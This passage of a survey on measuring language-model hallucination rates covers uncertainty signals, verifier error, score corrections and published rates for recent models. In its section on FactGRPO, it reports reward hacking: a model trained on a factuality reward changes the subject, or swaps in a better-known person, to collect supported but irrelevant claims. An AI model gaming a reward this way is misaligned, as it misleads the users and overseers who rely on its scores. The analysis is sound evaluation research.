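Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues in newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

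The share of hallucinations that models produce with high certainty depends on how researchers define certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions the model could demonstrably answer correctly came with high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting.

In long answers, one error can make the next one look more certain. If a chatbot has already written that Orvand won a nonexistent prize, it can easily add a date for the ceremony. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for errors that directly followed another error than for errors that began a run. The follow-on errors were also more common (10,900 to 2,858), although the ratio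 was only about two to one for the largest model. Their entropy was not zero, so a stricter threshold would catch some of them but also raise more false alarms. *IUQ* proposes adjusting each claim's score for unreliable claims earlier in the answer.

### True statements that vary

The opposite failure occurs when a true statement doesn't recur. Grouping answers by meaning handles differences in wording, but a question can also have several correct answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of checking the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The obvious question is what Ryan's profession was, and a model could truthfully answer comedian, writer, presenter or actress. Because these answers differ, the claim looks doubtful. A narrower question, such as whether Ryan was an actor, reveals the answer. This problem helps explain why asking about each claim worked so badly.

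Comparing claims with new biographies has a similar weakness, because a biographer must choose what to include. If only one of ten biographies mentions that Orvand trained under Dahl, the claim gets a poor score even though it is true.

A program can avoid penalising such omissions by checking only whether the other answers contradict the claim. Bouchard and colleagues tried this, but it performed worse than checking whether the other answers support the claim, for all five models on both sets of prompts. For example, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. Details that a model seldom mentioned were evidently more likely to be false, so ignoring omissions discards useful information.

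Penalising low-scoring claims still penalises many true ones. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones and 27 of the 72 true ones. *HACK* also reports that models gave many correct answers with low certainty, including on questions whose answers the model had learned.

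### From a signal to a rate

Calculating a hallucination rate requires a threshold for which scores count as hallucinations. Setting that threshold requires labelled claims, and the labels usually come from a source. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to set thresholds with statistical guarantees. It uses 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as cities and films, and GPT-4o labels every claim.

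Counting the flagged claims can give a badly wrong hallucination rate. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.69. At one threshold, it flagged 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If a model were wrong 10% of the time, this detector would flag 33% of its answers (0.57 × 10% + 0.30 × 90%). If the model were wrong half the time, the detector would flag 44%, so a fivefold increase in the error rate would raise the count by only a third.

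Anyone who knows the detector's two error rates can correct for this. If *F* is the share of answers flagged, the estimated share of wrong answers is

(*F* − 0.30) ÷ (0.57 − 0.30)

For *F* = 0.327, the formula correctly gives 10%. But a modest change in false alarms can make the estimate useless. If the detector flags only 25% of right answers in a new field, a model that is wrong 10% of the time has 28% of its answers flagged, and the formula gives an impossible rate of −7%.

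Bouchard and colleagues conclude from a test on Llama 4's answers that a threshold carries over between subjects. For the comparison with new answers, a threshold chosen on science and geography scored an F1 of 0.81 on biographies, and one chosen on biographies scored 0.84. However, F1 here measures how well the method finds true claims, and about 69% of the biography claims were true, so accepting every claim would also score about 0.81. On science and geography, accepting every claim would score about 0.85, slightly above both thresholds. The test therefore shows little about whether a threshold for finding false claims would carry over.

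*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) studied 600 answers by small models and found that the hallucination rate differed 37-fold between domains. Three of the six detection methods, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix.

The meaning of an uncertainty score can also depend on the material the model is given. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved passages. Uncertainty was a good signal when the passage contained enough evidence for an answer, but the same score could mean something else when the evidence was insufficient. On 875 human-labelled answers, the better of two methods had an AUROC of only 0.64.

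The evidence on whether probes work outside the data they were trained on is mixed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every method it tested did no better than chance on unfamiliar datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) covers six fields and five models, and concludes that the neurons associated with hallucination differ from field to field. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports a smaller drop, with AUROC falling by 9% to 12% on average for three kinds of probe. Obeso and colleagues' probes performed no worse on medical questions.

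The breadth of the training data may explain part of the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers from several models and many subjects. But their probes carried over less well when the form of the answer changed. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

The probes also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the original model's text. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score for a second model were 0.2 higher, AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would flag more claims. A developer who wants to compare two models' hallucination rates with these probes therefore needs labelled answers from both.

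## How far can the scores be trusted?

A method can work well for one purpose and badly for another. An editor correcting one answer needs the right verdict on each claim. Someone who publishes a model's hallucination rate needs the average to be right, and a developer choosing between two models only needs the method to rank them correctly.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 claims, and the evidence supports 60 of them. Two verifiers check the claims:

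| Verifier | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Right verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 90% | 70% |

Verifier A gets the average right because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Verifier B makes half as many mistakes, but they are all wrong acceptances, so its score is ten points too high. Verifier B will still rank two models correctly if it overrates both by about the same amount.

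A's mistakes cancel out only for this mix of claims. A accepts 25% of unsupported claims (10 of 40) and rejects 17% of supported ones (10 of 60). At the same error rates, a model with 90 supported claims in 100 would score about 78%, and one with 20 supported claims in 100 would score about 37%. The models would still be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 70 points to 41. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that an imperfect judge overrates models below a certain true score and underrates those above it. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, that score is 75%.

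### FActScore's error of less than 2%

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version of FActScore has an error rate of less than 2%. This is the gap, in percentage points, between the human and automatic scores for a whole system, not the share of individual verdicts that are wrong. To assess individual verdicts, they calculated an F1 score for finding unsupported claims, using claim lists that people had corrected. The table gives both measures for the three systems scored by hand.

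| Verifier | Gap: InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | F1: InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model with passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus the word-likelihood check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Random verdicts | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

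No single verifier keeps the error against human scores under two points for all three systems. The claimed error of less than 2% holds only if the user picks the best verifier for each system, and identifying it requires human scores.

The gap between the estimated and human scores can also be small when the individual verdicts are poor. Random verdicts give every system a score of about 50%, which happens to be close to InstructGPT's human score of 42.5%. For InstructGPT, they therefore produce a smaller gap than the Llama model with passages, although the Llama model is far better at finding unsupported claims.

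ChatGPT was the best of these verifiers on single claims for every system, but the Llama model with the extra check came closer to the average for two of the three. As with verifiers A and B, this is because most of ChatGPT's mistakes were wrong acceptances, whereas the Llama model wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others. Min and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a new model with both. In their small test on summaries of language-technology papers, the gap was 7.4 points.

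The rankings were more reliable than the scores themselves. Both recommended verifiers put the three systems in the right order, although the Llama model without the extra check put ChatGPT above PerplexityAI. Lage and Ostermann gave the same human-checked claims to four newer open models, and all four ranked the three systems correctly, even when their scores were far off. For InstructGPT, Qwen's score of 42.8% was almost exactly right, but Olmo's score of 67.1% was about 25 points too high. For PerplexityAI, Qwen's score was 19 points too low.

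These systems were far apart, which makes them easy to rank. Lage and Ostermann also compared their full program with the original on ten models and found correlations above 0.99. They conclude that the ranking stays the same, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the only close pair, change places. GPT-4 is 1.5 points ahead in one of the original configurations and half a point behind in the other.

Verifiers that check claims against supplied documents have the same problem. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on five of the sets, they both flagged fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On one set of summaries, all five verifiers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated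 the summarization systems' error rates and two overestimated them. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 13 percentage points too low for claims and up to 30 points too low for whole summaries, which fail if any claim is unsupported.

Godbole and Jia also report that GPT-4 Turbo ordered 26% of pairs of systems incorrectly, and MiniCheck 20%. They count an ordering as incorrect if the verifier found a statistically clear difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels did show. No verifier put a system clearly ahead when the human labels showed it was clearly worse.

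### Five training methods on one model

Published improvements are often only a few points, which is where errors in the scores matter most. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods of training models to be more factual. The developers of these methods had used different models, test sets and scores, so nobody could compare their results. None of the five reproduced in full, even in its original set-up:

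| Method | What the training favours | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with high factual precision | 5.6 points above standard training on biographies | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with good support | F1@100 rises by 24.8 points | Falls by 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals over wrong ones | Accuracy rises from 1.9% to 4.6% | Rises from 2.0% to 5.7% |
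| FactGRPO | Many supported claims | Biography precision rises by 21.2 points | Rises by 1.1 points |
| FAITH | Answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Precision rises by 1.2 points | Rises by 0.3 points |

KnowRL's gain reproduced, but the score leaves out refusals. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two, an accuracy of 5.7% on the 35 questions it attempted. FLAME's biography score also improved, but the claim that its training does not reduce helpfulness did not hold. A judge model preferred its answers to the standard model's 37.7% of the time, compared with a published 51.2%.

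Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each version wrote biographies and answered general requests for facts, and VeriScore checked the claims. The table gives the average factual precision before and after a language model filtered out irrelevant claims.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies | After filter | General requests | After filter |
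|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, but FAITH had learned from short answers, and its average biography was three words long. The other was a rise in FactGRPO's filtered F1@K on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342. This rise stopped being significant when *K*, the number of supported claims that earns full marks, went from 20 to 23.

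On short questions, no method clearly improved accuracy either. FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO about 18 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The comparison shows that gains measured on one model with one score may not hold for another model or score. The results don't prove that the methods can't work, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the common model and changed a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published training.

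### Scoring choices that outweigh the training

Training changed biography precision by at most seven points among the four methods that answer at length, and several scoring choices had effects at least as large.

The claim lists are unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, they got identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. Many of the differences may be only in wording. In a comparison of two programs' claims and verdicts described in *VeriFastScore*, 23.7% matched exactly, but 71.6% matched when paraphrases counted. Verification seems steadier than extraction. Across three runs on the same sentences, the balanced accuracy of ElementCheck's verifier had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points.

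Unstable lists matter when the gain is small. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 5.0). That range includes the 2.7-point gain they first measured for FactAlign's released model. They then scored the released model and its untrained counterpart together on the same 190 prompts. The gain was again 2.7 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 4.2, so chance was no longer a good explanation.

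The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests, excluding FAITH's very short answers. The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When the same verifier used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision on biographies fell by about twenty points, from 35% to 14% for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

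Changing the evidence source also changed the ranking. On biographies, FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A developer who used only Wikipedia could therefore have reported an improvement that didn't appear with web search.

A score can depend heavily on how answers with no verifiable claims are counted. FAITH's precision on general requests was 10% when those answers counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

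### A reward for true but off-topic claims

The weaknesses of a score become more serious when a model trains on it. FactGRPO gives each answer a reward based on *S*, the number of supported claims, and *T*, the number of all claims. In the released version, the reward is

*S* ÷ (1 + *T*) + 0.1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer

The second term is meant to favour relevant answers, but it is small. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model wrote that it had no information about such a person, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. That answer's first term was 0.93, the same as for an answer with 13 claims, all supported (13 ÷ 14). The Orvand biography, with six of its eight claims supported, would get 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. Even with the full bonus for relevance, it would reach only 0.77.

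The model therefore gets a higher reward for changing the subject to something it knows well than for attempting a biography and making two mistakes. When asked about the New Zealander Rangi Te Kanawa, it also switched to the much better-known soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in a biography. Both examples come from a run without the relevance term, but the model behaved in much the same way in a second run with the full reward.

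They call this reward hacking: a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Padding clearly raises the reward, but the evidence that training caused the padding is weaker. After such short training, about 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained off-topic claims, compared with 36% to 46% across all the models that answered at length.

### Two people check 300 claims

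Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore's verdicts by hand. They took 50 claims from each of the six models in the table, drawn evenly from the four combinations of supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, using the search results but without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
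|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore with the first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore with the second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| VeriScore with both, where they agreed | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The kappa of 0.65 is higher mainly because it excludes the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The annotators wrote the instructions themselves, yet their kappa with each other was 0.50, which also limits how precisely anyone can measure the verifier's accuracy.

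Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An editor could therefore mostly trust its approvals, but about a third of its warnings would be false alarms. Similarly, the relevance filter was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so its effect on precision is probably exaggerated.

### Correcting a score with human labels

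If VeriScore rejects too many supported claims, its scores are too low. The audit figures allow a rough correction. The untrained model's precision on biographies was about 0.35. Of the accepted claims, 97% are really supported. Of the other 65%, VeriScore wrongly rejected 35%. The corrected score is

0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

For general requests, the same calculation turns 0.62 into

0.62 × 0.97 + 0.38 × 0.35 = 0.73

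The correction is large for biographies because VeriScore rejected so many of their claims, but it is also imprecise. Judging from the published percentages, the annotators agreed on only about 80 rejected claims, so the 65% has a margin of error of about ten points. With that error alone, the corrected biography score could be between 0.50 and 0.63.

The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

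- The audited claims are typical of all accepted and rejected claims. They aren't a simple random sample, since irrelevant claims make up half of them and every model contributes 50, even FAITH with its very short answers.
- VeriScore's verdicts on the disputed claims are right as often as its verdicts on the others.
- Averaging over answers makes no difference. In fact, the untrained model's precision on biographies was 35% averaged by answer, but 12.0 of its 27.6 claims had support, which is 43%.
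- A rejected claim is equally likely to be supported in biographies and in general requests.

The last assumption has the largest effect. If nearly all of a model's claims are supported, most rejections will be mistakes, and if hardly any are, most rejections will be right. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer a correction that assumes something else: that the verifier accepts the same share of supported claims (its sensitivity) and rejects the same share of unsupported claims (its specificity) in both sets of text. The formula is

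corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction generalizes the one for uncertainty detectors in the previous section, and statisticians have used it for medical tests since 1978. The audit figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.81 and a specificity of about 0.93. With these values, 0.62 becomes 0.74, almost the same as before, but 0.35 becomes 0.38 instead of 0.57.

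The two corrections give similar results for general requests because VeriScore accepted about 60% of the audited claims on which the annotators agreed, close to the 62% it accepted for general requests overall. For biographies, the corrected result depends almost entirely on which assumption is used. The published audit combines both kinds of text, so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. A separate audit of biographies would show which one fits them better.

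Neither correction turns support into truth, because the annotators also judged the claims from the search results.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

A project can avoid most of these assumptions by having people label a random sample of the claims it wants to score. It could then simply use the human average, but a small sample gives an imprecise result. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, adds the automatic verdicts to make the estimate more precise. In its simplest form,

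estimate = automatic score on all claims + (human score − automatic score on the sample)

Suppose VeriScore accepts 62% of 5,000 claims, and people then label another 200 claims, chosen at random from the same answers. They find support for 140 (70%), while VeriScore accepts 120 (60%), wrongly rejecting 24 and wrongly accepting 4. VeriScore's score is therefore about ten points too low, so the corrected estimate is 72%. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is about 5.2 points. With the human labels alone, it would be 6.4 points, and reducing it to 5.2 would take about 300 labels.

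The estimate is right on average even if the verifier is biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the automatic verdicts by a weight, λ. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone. If the verifier is no better than guessing, the best weight is close to zero, and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels.

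Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. That result requires the labelled claims to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that if the labels come from an older collection with a different share of correct answers, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, while the other correction does not, as long as the verifier's error rates stay the same.

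Lee and colleagues' correction is worthwhile only if the judge is fairly accurate. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it can take about 200 human labels to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten points. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier test, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

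A correction formula also can't recover errors when the judge finds none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an automatic check of AI agents that handle transactions. People confirmed 23 defects, but where the check reports a defect rate of zero, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or below.

Comparing models is harder than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judge models put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 22 to 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but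 overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

The judges in that test were very poor at grading Gemma's answers, so the example is extreme. It is still a reason not to use one pooled audit to compare several models. Amatya and colleagues labelled 50 claims per model, which would be too few to correct each model's scores separately.

Other refinements reduce the number of labels needed. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) samples within groups, which could be biographies and medical answers, and gets narrower confidence intervals when the verifier's accuracy differs between them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings in which earlier human judgements determine which models people compare next.

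### What to report with a score

Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts, refusal rates and a score that takes relevance into account. Fiedler adds a checklist for automatic judges. Applied to claim-by-claim scores, their advice and the problems above suggest disclosing:

- the models used for extraction and verification, the evidence source and the date of the searches
- the number of prompts, refusals and claims per answer, and the treatment of answers with no claims
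- whether the score averages over answers or over claims, and the value of *K* if there is one
- precision with and without irrelevant claims
- the number of claims that people checked, how they were chosen, and how often the people agreed
- the verifier's error rates for supported and unsupported claims, separately for each model and subject
- the raw score beside any corrected one, with the correction's name and assumptions
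- a confidence interval, and whether it covers the choice of prompts, repeated scoring runs and the human labels

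## What rates do current models get, and do they carry over between domains?

Published hallucination rates for a single model can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. GPT-5-thinking, the version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, is a good example because several tests include it. The first five figures in the table come from two 2025 OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The next two come from the news site Aigazine's coverage of the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI's own report on the model's safety tests. The rest come from HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026.

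| Test | What the rate counts | Evidence | Search | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | Claims | Not named | On | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | Claims | Not named | On | 0.8% |
| FActScore's biography prompts | Claims | Not named | On | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT conversations | Claims | Not named | On | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT conversations | Answers with a major error | Not named | On | 4.8% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, later test | Claims | Web | Unclear | 1.1% |
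| ChatGPT-style prompts, later test | Answers with a major error | Web | Unclear | 7.3% |
| HalluHard, law | Claims with a citation | Cited source | Off | 46.9% |
| HalluHard, research | Claims with a citation | Cited source | Off | 87.3% |
| HalluHard, medicine | Claims with a citation | Cited source | Off | 83.8% |
| HalluHard, coding | Answers | Web | Off | 41.2% |

Search explains little of the gap between LongFact and HalluHard, since Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models reach hallucination rates of about 1% on LongFact even without search. The two tests differ mainly in their questions and their definitions of hallucination.

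### Questions that have become too easy

Song and colleagues used VeriScore in 2024 to compare 16 models on six sets of prompts, with Google snippets as evidence. All 16 scored highest on LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote about concepts and objects from 38 topics, mostly ones that many websites cover. GPT-4o, for example, had an F1@K of 86.7% on LongFact and 56.7% on biographies.

When the best models' hallucination rates fall to 1%, it is hard to measure differences between them, and much of the rate may come from the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects one in a hundred supported claims, even a model that never hallucinates will get a rate of 1%. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate in summaries, replaced its test set because the leading models' scores had become too close together.

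### What HalluHard asks and what it counts

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an existing collection. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical questions from published clinical guidelines. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol, and a model that can't name five real ones may invent the rest.

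Each conversation has three turns, with another model playing the user and asking a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. Hallucination rates rose in later turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and often saw them repeat a wrong citation. But across seven models, only 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn of research conversations reappeared later, so repeated references explain only part of the high rates. Rates fell in coding, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

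Fan and colleagues define a statement as hallucinated if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it was given support it. In practice, their judge checks each claim against the cited source instead, so even a true claim counts as hallucinated if that source doesn't support it. GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate of 87.3% therefore doesn't mean that 87.3% of its statements about research were false.

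Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

Fan and colleagues judged all 600 coding answers. To save money in the other three fields, they used only 100 of the opening questions per field and judged up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. The table shows some of the results in per cent. Its last column averages only the three fields scored by claim.

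| Model | Search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Published average | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
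| Gemini 3 Pro | Off | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Off | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 77.5 |

The published average combines three rates measured per claim with a coding rate measured per answer, so it is neither a rate per claim nor a rate per answer. If every coding answer contained a total of ten imports and function calls, and errors were independent, a 29% rate per answer would correspond to about 3% of imports and calls. Averages that exclude coding are easier to interpret. On those averages, search cut Opus 4.5's rate by more than half but GPT-5.2-thinking's by only a quarter.

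Turning on search also reversed the order of these two models in all four fields. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower rate in law, research and medicine, and Opus 4.5 had the lower rate in coding. The reversal in law could easily be chance, because the models were only 2.6 points apart with search on and each rate has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points. The margin is larger if claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together.

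Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers, also affected GPT-5.2's rate. In law without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort (the default) and 25.7% with high effort. The setting made almost no difference for Opus 4.5.

### Invented references and misreported ones

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how many claims had a faulty reference. Subtracting these from all the hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source for something it doesn't support.

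| Model | Search | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported content | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models. But GPT-5.2-thinking attributed unsupported content to real sources almost as often as before, while Opus 4.5 did so half as often. A reader who only checks that the references exist would miss most of the remaining errors.

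The difference between the models may be due more to which sources they chose than to how carefully they read them. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited far more encyclopedic pages, so Opus 4.5 may have been able to read more of the sources it cited.

### OpenAI's figures for newer models

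OpenAI's own results show how hard it is to follow even one developer's progress. In the chart of ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor o3, both with search on. According to Aigazine, a later test put GPT-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims at 1.1%. But the share of its answers with a major error was higher in the later test, at 7.3% instead of 4.8%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, possibly because the prompts, grader, search setting or model version changed.

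In that later test, 0.8% of the claims in GPT-5.2-thinking's answers were wrong, and 5.8% of the same answers contained a major error. Long answers give a model many chances to make a mistake. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reports that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure probably means 23% fewer wrong claims, because a model that is already right more than 81% of the time can't become 23% more likely to be right. OpenAI attributes the gap between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If errors are rare, about a quarter more claims would explain the gap.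 OpenAI doesn't specify in the system card what evidence the claims were checked against or whether search was on.

Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. This figure is also relative, so it could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, which would be very different risks for a patient. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged, so it also depends on the prompts.

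OpenAI's next two system cards report the share of answers with any error and how often a model repeats the specific error that a user flagged, but they don't give error rates for individual claims. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that the rates don't represent ordinary ChatGPT use, because the flagged conversations are especially likely to cause hallucinations. These results are good evidence that OpenAI's models have improved on this kind of conversation, but they can't be compared with results from LongFact or HalluHard.

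### Does one field predict another?

A model's hallucination rate doesn't carry over between domains. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on HalluHard was 33.5% in law and 75.3% in research, although the same judge applied nearly the same rules. The ranking of models might still carry over, and that would be enough for someone choosing between them.

Song and colleagues tested this by comparing how models ranked on each of the six sets of prompts with how they ranked by average score. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.56 for ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to 0.83 for biographies. These values somewhat overstate how well the ranking on one set predicts the ranking on the others, because each set is also part of the average.

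The 16 models form 120 pairs. According to the published scores, the model that does better on biographies does worse on LongFact in 21 of these pairs, and worse on ShareGPT in 36. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, came first on ShareGPT and eleventh on biographies.

Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Each model answered only 50 prompts per set, and 11 of the 16 ShareGPT scores were within about six points of one another. F1@K also depends on how much a model writes, so a model can change rank without becoming more or less accurate.

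The same count is possible for HalluHard's 15 configurations without search, which form 105 pairs:

| Fields compared | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| Research and medicine | 6 |
| Law and research | 7 |
| Law and medicine | 14 |
| Law and coding | 15 |
| Research and coding | 19 |
| Medicine and coding | 25 |

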